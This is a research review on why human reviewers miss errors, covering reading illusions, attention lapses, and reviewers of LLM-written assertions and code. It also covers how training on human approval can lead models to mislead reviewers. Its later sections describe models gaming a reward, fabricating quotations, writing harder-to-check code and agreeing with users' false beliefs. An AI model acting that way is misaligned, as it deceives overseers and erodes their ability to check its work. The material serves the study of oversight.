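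Paying people to be accurate has little effect. In two experiments with 613 German students in total, some could win or lose up to 30 cents on each of 40 questions. Across both experiments, students gave slightly fewer Moses-type answers when more money was at stake, but correct answers did not rise significantly in either one.

More time helps somewhat. In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) asked 100 people to answer questions twice. People first had five seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then could take as long as they liked. The options always included saying that the question could not be answered in its present form.

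| Kind of question | Correct at first | Correct with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89% | 92% |
| Containing a false name or detail | 20% | 36% |

On 63% of the faulty questions, people were wrong both under time pressure and in their final answer. About half of the correct final answers had already been correct under time pressure, so some people catch such errors at once.

In the same experiments, however, people who accepted a faulty question were less confident in their answers than people who were answering a sound one, even under time pressure. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong and answered anyway. Christianson's readers were no less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, but that is a different comparison, and the sentences had a different kind of flaw. It might be worth asking reviewers how sure they are of each verdict and sending the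 doubtful ones to someone else, although a small drop in average confidence may not identify many individual mistakes.

*Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people were better at catching faulty questions when such questions were more common. When a system is usually right, reviewers may therefore find its few errors harder to spot.

### A sentence that means the opposite

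In 1979 Peter Wason and Shuli Reich discussed the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Almost everyone takes it to mean that people should never ignore a head injury, however slight. Its literal meaning is the reverse, which is easier to see beside another sentence with the same structure:

*No missile is too small to be banned.*

*No head injury is too trivial to be ignored.*

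"No missile is too small to be banned" means that we should ban all missiles, however small. By the same grammar, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that we should ignore all head injuries, however trivial. The usual reading, that we should treat them all, would need a different ending, as in "No head injury is too trivial to be treated".

Unlike the Moses question, which contains one false word, the head-injury sentence has no single word out of place, since a sentence about head injuries might well contain "trivial" and "ignored". The mistake is in how the words combine. "No", "too" and "ignored" are each negative in some way, and a reader who doesn't work through them in order can fall back on what a sensible person would say about head injuries. Wason and Reich wrote that people often rejected the correct reading even after hearing it explained, "as if the informants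 literally could not see an alternative view" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Grammatical Illusions*, 2020).

Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023), in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, explain these misreadings as fairly reasonable. People make slips when they write and speak, so a reader tries to recover what the writer probably meant. If a sentence is absurd but a small change would make it sensible, the reader may assume the change without noticing. The theory predicts more misreadings when the intended meaning is more plausible and when the sentence is closer to a sensible alternative. Four experiments supported both predictions.

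Reading a sentence as the sensible thing its writer probably meant works well when the writer did mean it, but a reviewer often can't assume that. If a model drafts a monitoring rule that says "No alert is too minor to be dismissed", a human reviewer will probably take it to mean that even minor alerts must not be dismissed, and miss the error. A program or another model that takes the rule literally could then dismiss every alert.

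### A missing verb

Some sentences seem better when a necessary part is missing. Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported this in 1999 for centre-embedded sentences with three levels, such as:

*The bridge that the engineer who the city hired designed last year had a serious flaw.*

The sentence has three subjects and three verbs. The city hired the engineer, the engineer designed the bridge, and the bridge had a flaw. Without the middle verb and the words that go with it, the sentence becomes:

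*The bridge that the engineer who the city hired had a serious flaw.*

Now "the engineer" has no verb, so the sentence is ungrammatical. Yet *Information Structure Influences Depth of Syntactic Processing* describes experiments in which readers rated sentences shortened in this way as easier to understand than the complete ones.

Memory is the most likely explanation. By the time readers reach "hired", they have been waiting for several verbs and may have forgotten one, so the complete sentence seems to have a verb too many. The same strain on memory makes the sentence about the auditor and the bank hard to read, but here it also keeps readers from noticing the gap, because they can notice that a word is missing only if they still expect it. The effect also depends on the language, since German readers, who are used to several verbs at the end of a clause, do notice when one is missing.

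Gaps of this kind probably matter little in ordinary prose, where three-level sentences are rare. A comparable failure in code or a proof would be a case that the author promised several steps earlier to handle but never did. Experiments on sentences can't show whether people overlook those omissions for the same reason.

### Easy text and judged truth

Ease of reading can also affect whether people believe what they read. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to see against a white background. People judged the hard-to-see statements true about half the time, as would be expected from guessing, and the easy-to-see ones somewhat more often. The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading, or *fluency*, as a sign that a statement is familiar, and familiar statements are more often true. Repeating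 a statement also tends to make people believe it more, and this effect is better established.

The effect of print was modest, and it appeared with facts that most people could not have known. It is therefore less of a concern for a reviewer who can look things up than for one judging claims at the edge of their knowledge.

If easy text lowers suspicion, hard text might raise it. Adam Alter and colleagues argued this in 2007 after giving 40 Princeton students a short test of problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Half the students read the problems in a clear font, and 90% of them got at least one wrong. The other half read them in a faint font that was hard to read, and only 35% did. The researchers concluded that difficulty makes people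 distrust their first answer and think more carefully.

The finding did not hold up when Andrew Meyer and colleagues (2015) combined the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 people. The font made no difference to how many problems people solved, although they took slightly longer over the hard-to-read ones. Meyer and colleagues also found no effect when they looked separately at stronger and weaker reasoners, at problems on paper and on screen, and at different settings.

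*Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) tested the idea on the Moses illusion. A hard-to-read font led fewer people to answer "two" to the question about Moses, but it also led fewer people to answer an undistorted question correctly. The larger failure makes the reliability of this result doubtful. Even if the result is reliable, it resembles a reviewer objecting to more of everything, not getting better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones.

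These studies varied the print but not the wording, so they do not directly test whether convoluted sentences make people more careful. But readers understood and remembered less when the wording was legalese, and there is no good reason to expect a gain in vigilance large enough to make up for that. Developers who want more careful review shouldn't make outputs harder to read, nor should they assume that clear outputs will make reviewers more careful.

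Most of these experiments used single sentences or trivia questions, and the readers were mainly students and online volunteers with little at stake. Expert reviewers have more knowledge, can reread and run tests, and are usually looking for errors. They also read far longer texts, where recognizing a false detail may depend on something many pages back. These error rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a professional reviewer would miss a mistake in an AI output. The graduate students who missed errors in their own subjects are the closest match to professional reviewers, and their results suggest that experts miss fewer errors but still miss some.

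## Attention limits in reviewing long text and machine-written code

A reviewer who is able to understand every line of a log can still miss the important one because they were thinking about something else when they reached it. Experiments with single sentences and trivia questions are of little use for studying this failure, since each item takes only a few seconds. Over longer tasks, people's minds wander, they become less alert, and they overlook things that rarely appear.

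### Why attention fails

Psychologists use the term *mind wandering* for thoughts unrelated to the task at hand. Readers' minds wander about 30% of the time, according to *Mind wandering during first- and foreign-language reading*. Researchers usually measure this by interrupting people as they read and asking whether their minds were on the text. In *Mind wandering while reading easy and difficult texts*, Feng, D'Mello and Graesser (2013) used this method with easy texts and with difficult ones, which had rarer words and more complicated sentences. Readers' minds wandered more often during the difficult texts, and the wandering also harmed their comprehension more, perhaps because a reader who drifts off during an easy passage can guess what they missed.

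Other studies disagree about whether harder texts make minds wander more. *Mind wandering increases linearly with text difficulty* reports the effect in its title, but it also describes an experiment in which college students' minds wandered more during easy texts, at least when they expected to find the texts dull. Easy texts may leave people with attention to spare, which could also happen to a reviewer who reads dozens of clear, routine summaries a day.

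The amount of text on the screen also matters. *On the relation between reading difficulty and mind-wandering* found that difficult passages lead to more mind-wandering partly because they put more words on the screen at a time. With difficulty held constant, readers' minds still wandered more during longer sections. Showing reviewers an output in smaller pieces might therefore help, although keeping their attention on the text would not guarantee that they find its errors. *Demotivated, but still attentive* cites a meta-analysis in which the correlation between mind-wandering and comprehension was only −0.21.

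Alertness also declines with time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, equal steps and report the occasional step that was twice as long. Over two hours, they missed more of the long steps after the first half-hour than during it. An average reader covers about 7,000 words in half an hour, so a long log can take a reviewer well past that point. But most logs are more interesting than a dial, and a reader who notices a lapse can go back and reread.

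People are also bad at finding things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the same problem in trained radiologists and airport security staff.

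Very rare targets are even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, points out that a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer on mammograms than cancer itself. The same is probably true of software, where bugs may be fairly common but any one kind can be very rare.

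Wolfe and his colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairing searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. These bursts also produced more false alarms, which suggests that people became more willing to report a target but not necessarily better at recognizing one.

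Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that many catch their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to inattention. They measured how often 60 participants' minds wandered while searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for an hour is at risk of missing an error both because errors are rare and because the reviewer has probably stopped concentrating.

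These results apply only partly to reading. A gun has a recognizable shape in an X-ray, and the screener knows what to look for before the image appears. A false claim often looks like the true claims around it, and a reader can find it only by understanding it and comparing it with something else. Miss rates from visual search are therefore poor estimates of how many errors a reader will miss. But the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare probably does apply to reading, because it depends on how soon people stop looking and how readily they object, and reviewers make both decisions. People are likewise better at catching faulty questions, like the one about Moses, when such questions are more common.

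### Short, medium and long explanations

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether short explanations are easier to check than long ones, as they might be if long texts strain attention. The 24 participants worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration. Each judged 15 answers that GPT-5 had given to questions from a test of critical thinking. In one question, GPT-5 had to decide whether a statement assumed that freedom of speech hasn't always been an important part of democracy. The statement was that freedom of speech is important in modern society, and that no country that dictates opinions by law is a democracy. GPT-5 concluded that the statement doesn't assume this, explaining that it makes no claim about history.

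Eight of the 15 answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the final yes-or-no conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. They divided the answers into three groups by length and estimated how often people judged each kind correctly.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
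| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The false acceptance rate was about 75% for short answers, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may give people enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

The evidence for an ideal length is weak. The intervals are wide and overlap. The seven wrong answers were spread over three groups, so each estimate is based on only two or three texts. The researchers also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so the medium group may have contained errors that were easier to spot. The longest answer had only 150 words, which takes less than 40 seconds to read at average speed, so the experiment can't show what happens to a reviewer's attention over ten pages.

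The planted errors were also unusual, because each wrong conclusion contradicted the sound reasoning above it. A reader could catch the error by comparing the last line with the rest, and some participants remarked on a switch at the end. A mistake within the reasoning, followed by a conclusion that agrees with it, might well be harder to find. It is more certain that people did much worse on wrong answers than on correct ones at every length, even though nearly half of the answers they saw were wrong.

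### Checking machine-written assertions

An *assertion* is a line of code that stops a program with an error if some condition is false. Programmers use assertions to test whether a function, a small reusable piece of a program, gives the right result. Some researchers have proposed that people review AI-generated assertions instead of all the code an AI writes, because assertions are much shorter and a computer can then test the code against them. This approach works only if people can tell a good assertion from a bad one.

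In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. Each programmer saw ten items, because people in a pilot began to lose attention after that. Each item had a short function, a description of its purpose and an assertion about its result, usually with a comment explaining the assertion. The programmers had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was too. Each of the 26 functions had one correct and one incorrect assertion from OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

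The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in judging both kinds, at roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, and no less confident when their judgments were wrong. Neither their experience nor their skill in Python predicted their accuracy.

The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions (H = 0.49) and 26% of the correct ones (FA = 0.26), whereas tossing a coin would have rejected about half of each. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 and their criterion (c) about 0.3, so they could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting assertions. The careful reviewer who caught eight errors in ten had a d′ of 1.95.

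One of the functions in the experiment takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and answers whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. An AI-generated assertion for it has four parts:

| Part of the assertion | Effect |
|---|---|
| `not ret or` | Passes at once if the function answered "no" |
| `abs(j-i) < threshold` | Otherwise, requires two numbers closer together than the threshold |
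| `for i in numbers for j in numbers` | Tries every pairing of numbers in the list |
| `if i != j` | Skips a pairing if the two numbers are equal |

Suppose the list is 2, 2, 9 and the threshold is 1. The two 2s are zero apart, so the correct answer is "yes". When the function returns that answer, the assertion checks for a close pair. It skips the pair of 2s because the numbers are equal, and 2 and 9 are too far apart, so it stops the program with an error even though the function was right.

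The condition `i != j` was presumably meant to avoid comparing a number with itself. That would require comparing positions in the list, but here `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves. Programmers conventionally use `i` and `j` for positions, so the condition looks right to anyone who doesn't check what the letters stand for, much as "Moses" looks right in a question about the Ark. Only 18% of the programmers who judged the incorrect assertion for this function rejected it.

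The assertion has another flaw, which is that it accepts any "no". A function that always answered "no" would pass every time.

Programmers did even worse on a function that lists the numbers two lists have in common, each once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. The incorrect assertion rebuilds the result from the first list and gets 1, 1, so it rejects the correct answer. One of its conditions seems to remove repeats, but it counts how often each number occurs in the function's result, where repeats have already been removed. Only 10% of programmers caught the error, while 92% recognized the correct assertion for the same function. These percentages are rough, because only about 14 people on average judged each assertion.

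Programmers did not always lean towards accepting assertions. For a function that matches parentheses, only 18% accepted the correct assertion. 75% caught an incorrect assertion that left out the requirement that all the numbers be integers. The researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud and found that many compared the assertion with the description piece by piece. This works well when a piece is missing, but badly when every piece seems to be there and one of them does something slightly different.

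The surest way to show that an assertion is wrong is to find an input that breaks it. In the think-aloud study, programmers used such an input in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they were confirming a suspicion they already had. A reviewer who isn't suspicious may therefore not look for a counterexample. Asking reviewers to try one awkward input, such as a list with a repeated number, before they approve anything could be a quick remedy, although the study did not test it. Programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of their 50 judgements, and seven of those 12 were wrong.

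Programmers who rejected an incorrect assertion also spent longer on it than those who accepted it, an average of 123 seconds compared with 97. People spent about 20 seconds longer when an accurate comment accompanied the assertion than when there was no comment, but they were not significantly more accurate.

The researchers predicted before collecting their data that comments would help, but overall they did not. Accuracy was 54% when a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions and 63% when there was no comment, though the statistically significant difference was between incomplete comments and exact ones. The programmers were nevertheless more confident with an incomplete comment than with none (4.25 and 3.99). A model can easily write an incomplete comment, because a summary always leaves something out.

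Newer models probably write better assertions than these, and a reviewer at work could run the code and see it fail. On the other hand, half of the assertions were incorrect, far more than a reviewer would usually expect. Research on visual search suggests that programmers would catch a smaller share of the errors if they were rarer. The functions were also only a few lines long, so programmers were unlikely to lose track of the code.

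### Does it matter who wrote the code?

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful with code they believe a machine wrote. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels in two of the files attributed certain passages to an AI tool, although people had written all of the code. The researchers varied which passages were labelled, so some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the label and not from the quality of the code.

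Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, by about 5 seconds (a third) for one six-line passage and about 15 seconds (60%) for a 25-line passage. There was no meaningful difference for very short passages. The longer viewing times are mildly reassuring because they suggest that people don't simply approve machine-written code without checking it. Viewing time also didn't clearly fall as the session went on, although each file took at most ten minutes.

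It is less clear that the reviewers read more carefully. Many said they had been more thorough with the labelled code, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of about the same length as before. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading. Some of the extra time may have gone to reading the label itself, which included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt in their review, and some went back and forth between it and the code to see whether they matched.

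The label also changed the criteria that twelve reviewers applied to the code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for style problems, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. If that happens in real reviews, the people who trust AI most could be the least likely to catch its logic errors. The researchers planted faults to make the task realistic but did not measure how many of them the reviewers found, so the study cannot show whether looking longer led to better reviews. Khojah and colleagues also cite earlier eye-tracking research in which reviewers shifted their attention from the code to its tests when they believed a machine had written a change.

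Machine-written code does not seem to be harder to read on average. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written code with code from five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, on 1,000 programming tasks from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The models' code scored higher for readability than the human version in 57% of comparisons on the open-source tasks and 51% on the puzzles. The overall difference was statistically significant but small.

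These results come from an automatic scoring model, not human readers. The model used features such as line length, naming and layout, and it matched experts' labels on about three-quarters of a test set. All the functions were in Python and had at most 100 lines, so the comparison doesn't measure how easily a person can follow a large program. Results from finished commercial models also don't show the effects of every kind of training. In at least one experiment, training a model on human approval made its programs less readable.

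The researchers examined a sample of the less readable programs by hand and found that those written by people and by models also had different faults. The human-written programs most often lacked necessary comments or had an inconsistent style. The model-written programs were most often too complicated, and many had comments that only repeated what the code showed. Some also used unfamiliar software libraries without explaining why. Tidy formatting can make such code look easier to review than it is. A reviewer who has learned to associate messy code with bugs may not suspect a neat but needlessly complicated function.

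### Code the reviewer did not write

People who write a program themselves learn how it works as they go. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much of this understanding they lose when an AI helps. The 35 participants (students, academics and professional developers) each wrote one small Java program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. They also read the description of a third task but wrote no program for it. The researchers then planted four faults in each of a participant's two programs and five in a finished program for the third task. Participants had not known in advance that they would have to find the faults.

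| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Share of marked faults that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants found faults more slowly in the program they had written with AI than in their own, and they missed more of them. The estimated times per fault account for differences between participants and between tasks. The experiment measured memory as well as understanding, since participants said they recognized 59% of the faults they found in their own code, and 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code, because they remembered the original.

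Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to write a program with the AI assistant and nearly 25 minutes without it, but they then took half a minute longer to find faults in the AI-assisted program. They understood that program much better than one they had never seen. People who kept more of the assistant's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find faults afterwards. Ten participants, one of whom summed up the approach as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially.

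The unfamiliar program is the most important of the three for oversight, because someone who reviews a change that an AI agent made on its own has neither written the code nor worked through it in a chat. In this experiment, people in that position missed a third of the faults and took more than two and a half times as long to find each one as they did in their own code. They were also the most likely to object to correct code. Reviewers have always had to read other people's programs, but a human author could usually answer questions from memory. As agents write more of the code, there may be nobody who ever understood it that way.

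The programs were small enough to finish in one session, and several participants expected the gap to grow with the size of the task. The faults were simple changes to correct code, such as adding one to a number or swapping a plus for a minus. An AI's mistakes may be harder to find because they can affect the whole design. The assistant was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might write code closer to what people expect, or might lead them to read less of it.

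### Pointing reviewers to confusing code

Language models may be able to show reviewers where to slow down. Programmers have a catalogue of *atoms of confusion*, researchers' term for short, legal pieces of code that often mislead readers. In Java, for example, `R = 3 + V1++` adds 3 to `V1` before raising `V1` by one. If `V1` is 4, `R` becomes 7, but a hurried reader may think it is 8. Writing `R = 3 + V1` and `V1++` as separate statements does the same thing and avoids the confusion.

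Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, tested whether such code is also harder for a language model to predict. They measured *perplexity*, which for a single token (a word or symbol) is one divided by the probability the model assigns to it. A token with a probability of one in 512 has a perplexity of 512, or a surprisal of 9 bits. Across 72 pairs of programs, perplexity was reliably higher for the confusing code. In one example, the highest perplexity in the critical part of the code was 555 in the confusing version and 1 in the clear version.

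They compared these results with earlier recordings of brain activity from 24 programmers who had read the same code. Where the model's perplexity was higher, the programmers tended to show a stronger version of a brain response that also occurs when a sentence ends in an unexpected but sensible way. The correlation was 0.47 for the known confusing passages and close to zero for their clear versions. So perplexity seems to indicate how confusing a confusing passage is, but not how hard ordinary code is to read.

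The researchers then used peaks in perplexity to look for confusing code automatically. The method found 64% of the known confusing passages, but it flagged almost as many places in the clear programs (112) as in the confusing ones (115). Some of the flags in the clear programs may have been justified, since even there programmers' brain responses tended to be stronger where the flagged code had higher perplexity. A reviewer using this method would still have to look at a lot of harmless code.

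Such a tool would find code that is hard to read rather than code that is wrong. All the atoms of confusion were correct, and most of the programmers who accepted `i != j` do not seem to have found it confusing. The condition is very common in Python, so a language model would probably not assign it a low probability.

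## How training on human approval can hide errors

The faulty `i != j` assertion can mislead programmers, though nobody chose it for that reason. Training on human approval could unintentionally favour such errors, because a model earns the same reward for a mistake that reviewers miss as for a correct answer.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Training on approval makes a model produce more of the outputs that reviewers approve.
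2. When outputs are hard to check, reviewers approve some wrong ones.
3. Some of a model's errors are easier to miss than others.

If all three are true, training removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, which may become more common. This can happen even if the model has no intention to deceive.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an early case from 2017. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by asking people which of two video clips looked closer to success. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

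Reviewers have similar trouble with text. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating chatbots, found that participants often skimmed answers or looked for keywords, and rarely penalised a model for offering related information when it did not know the answer.

In an invented example of how training can affect different kinds of error, one round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

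| Kind of answer | Share before training | Approval rate | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 90% | 83% |
| Obviously wrong | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Subtly wrong | 10% | 80% | 12% |

Training raises the model's accuracy from 60% to 83%. But the share of wrong answers that reviewers approve also rises, from about 28% to 61%, because most of the remaining errors are subtle. Out of every 100 answers, reviewers approve 11 wrong ones before training and 10 afterwards, so people who rely on the review benefit very little from the gain in accuracy.

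Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this. In an idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows with its reward, then rescales. The frequency of any trait that an answer either has or lacks then changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the trait's frequency before training, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it, and Z is the average weight of all answers. For the subtle errors in the table, p is 0.1, m₁ is 0.8, m₀ is about 0.63 and Z is 0.65, which gives an increase of 2.3 percentage points. A trait becomes more common whenever answers that have it get more weight on average than answers that lack it.

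Shapira and colleagues applied this to *sycophancy*, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They used publicly available reward models to score responses to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, comparing 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several responses to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

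Training on flawed approval can still improve a model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model against an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers, called hacks. When the share of hacks started at 50%, acceptance rose while correctness fell. At 30%, both rose at first, but correctness later began to fall. At 10%, both rose throughout the experiment. Training on approval is therefore most dangerous on tasks where a model already makes many errors that the reviewer misses.

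### A test with human reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, carried out the first systematic test of the argument with human reviewers. It is now partly of historical interest, since the two models had only about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers distinguished three rewards:

- **True correctness** is what the developer wants. The experiment took it from answer keys and thorough software tests.
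- **Human judgement** is the verdict of a reviewer with limited time.
- **The training reward** is an automatic stand-in for human judgement, because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different rewards, one from a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other from a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34. The training reward required it to pass only the two easiest. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and this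 crude reward agreed with a reviewer's verdicts almost as well as another reviewer did.

The 35 people who reviewed the answers to questions were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

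| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

Training barely improved the models' true correctness, but reviewers approved more of their answers. With the task-specific reward, reviewers were less accurate than if they had guessed at random. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in those rates doesn't come from training having solved the problems whose errors were easy to spot.

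Reviewers put in at least as much effort after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 70% of the reviewers in every condition.

The researchers also trained models directly on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and the false acceptance rate rose far less, so the flawed training reward probably caused most of the increase. On the questions, though, these models' explanations were often unconvincing and left reviewers unsure, since training on correctness alone does not reward good explanations.

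The three-minute limit makes the question results hard to apply elsewhere. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take nearly 16 minutes to read at 238 words per minute. In three minutes a reviewer could read about 700 words, less than a fifth of an average passage, with no time left for the model's argument. Reviewers could only search the passage for support or trust the argument. Reviewers with half an hour might have caught many more of the errors.

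### Harder to read or easier to believe

The incorrect programs became harder to read after training. They had fewer helper functions, which are named parts of a program that each do one job and that a reader can check separately. They also had higher cyclomatic complexity, meaning more separate paths through the code. Reviewers struggled to follow the nested loops and conditions, so they relied on tests instead. But training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests, the kind that reviewers wrote.

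One problem in the experiment concerns a cinema clerk who sells 25-ruble tickets to a line of people, each with a single note of 25, 50 or 100 rubles. The clerk starts with no money, and the program has to say whether everyone can get change. Suppose a program wrongly accepts a 50-ruble note only if the previous customer paid with a 25. (This is a simplified error, not one from the experiment.)

| Notes, in order | Can everyone get change? | Program's answer |
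|---|---|---|
| 25, 50 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | No | No |
| 25, 25, 50, 50 | Yes | No |

A reviewer who tests the program on only the two short lines will approve it. A reviewer who can follow the code may notice that it never counts the clerk's 25-ruble notes, without having to think of the third test.

Something similar happened with a real pair of programs. The one written before training passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough for reviewers to see that it failed to handle one condition. The one written after training passed only 32.6%, but its structure was so complicated that reviewers wrote three tests instead, all of which it passed.

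The arguments about the passages misled people for other reasons. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but reviewers found the later inventions more convincing. In a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations that cited studies and dollar figures. The reviewer agreed, citing the statistics as a reason. The model also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. After training, it defended the wrong answer throughout.

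Consistent arguments are easier to read, but they give reviewers fewer clues to errors, such as the contradictions that some of Friedman's participants noticed. A readability constraint might therefore have helped with the programs but not with the arguments. For the arguments, software that checks whether each quotation appears in the passage would have been more useful, though it would not catch genuine quotations that the model chose selectively.

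Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the errors with a *probe*, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Similar probes had been almost perfect at recognising flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the models trained for human approval, the probe did little better than chance.

### What the critics dispute

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and concluded that its training was not realistic. The reward models for the questions were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The code also cut the text to about 480 tokens, so the model in training received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened passage contained too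 little information to answer the question. When the three researchers reran the original training with the general reward model, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern seems fragile.

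The critique offers another explanation for the unreadable programs. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage dense code without helper functions, whatever reviewers think of it. The critics did not rerun the programming experiment, so nobody knows how much of the effect comes from the limit. The comparison by Ye and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since it found commercial models' code about as readable as human code on average.

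In response, Wen and colleagues said that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because real reviewers also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defense of the reward models, since a person with three minutes can't read the passage either, and a reward model that never sees it is an extreme version of that reviewer. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained. A model that can't find the right answer can earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive. The paper had described its method as a standard form of RLHF, and that description is hard to defend for the question task.

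Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general argument, and they note that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in commercial systems. Their experiment had no human reviewers and covered only the general reward model, so it can't show how often people would accept the 28% of answers that were still wrong. In the invented example, too, accuracy and the false acceptance rate rose together. Wen's percentages are therefore best treated as an example of what can happen when approval is almost unrelated to the truth, not as an estimate for RLHF in general.

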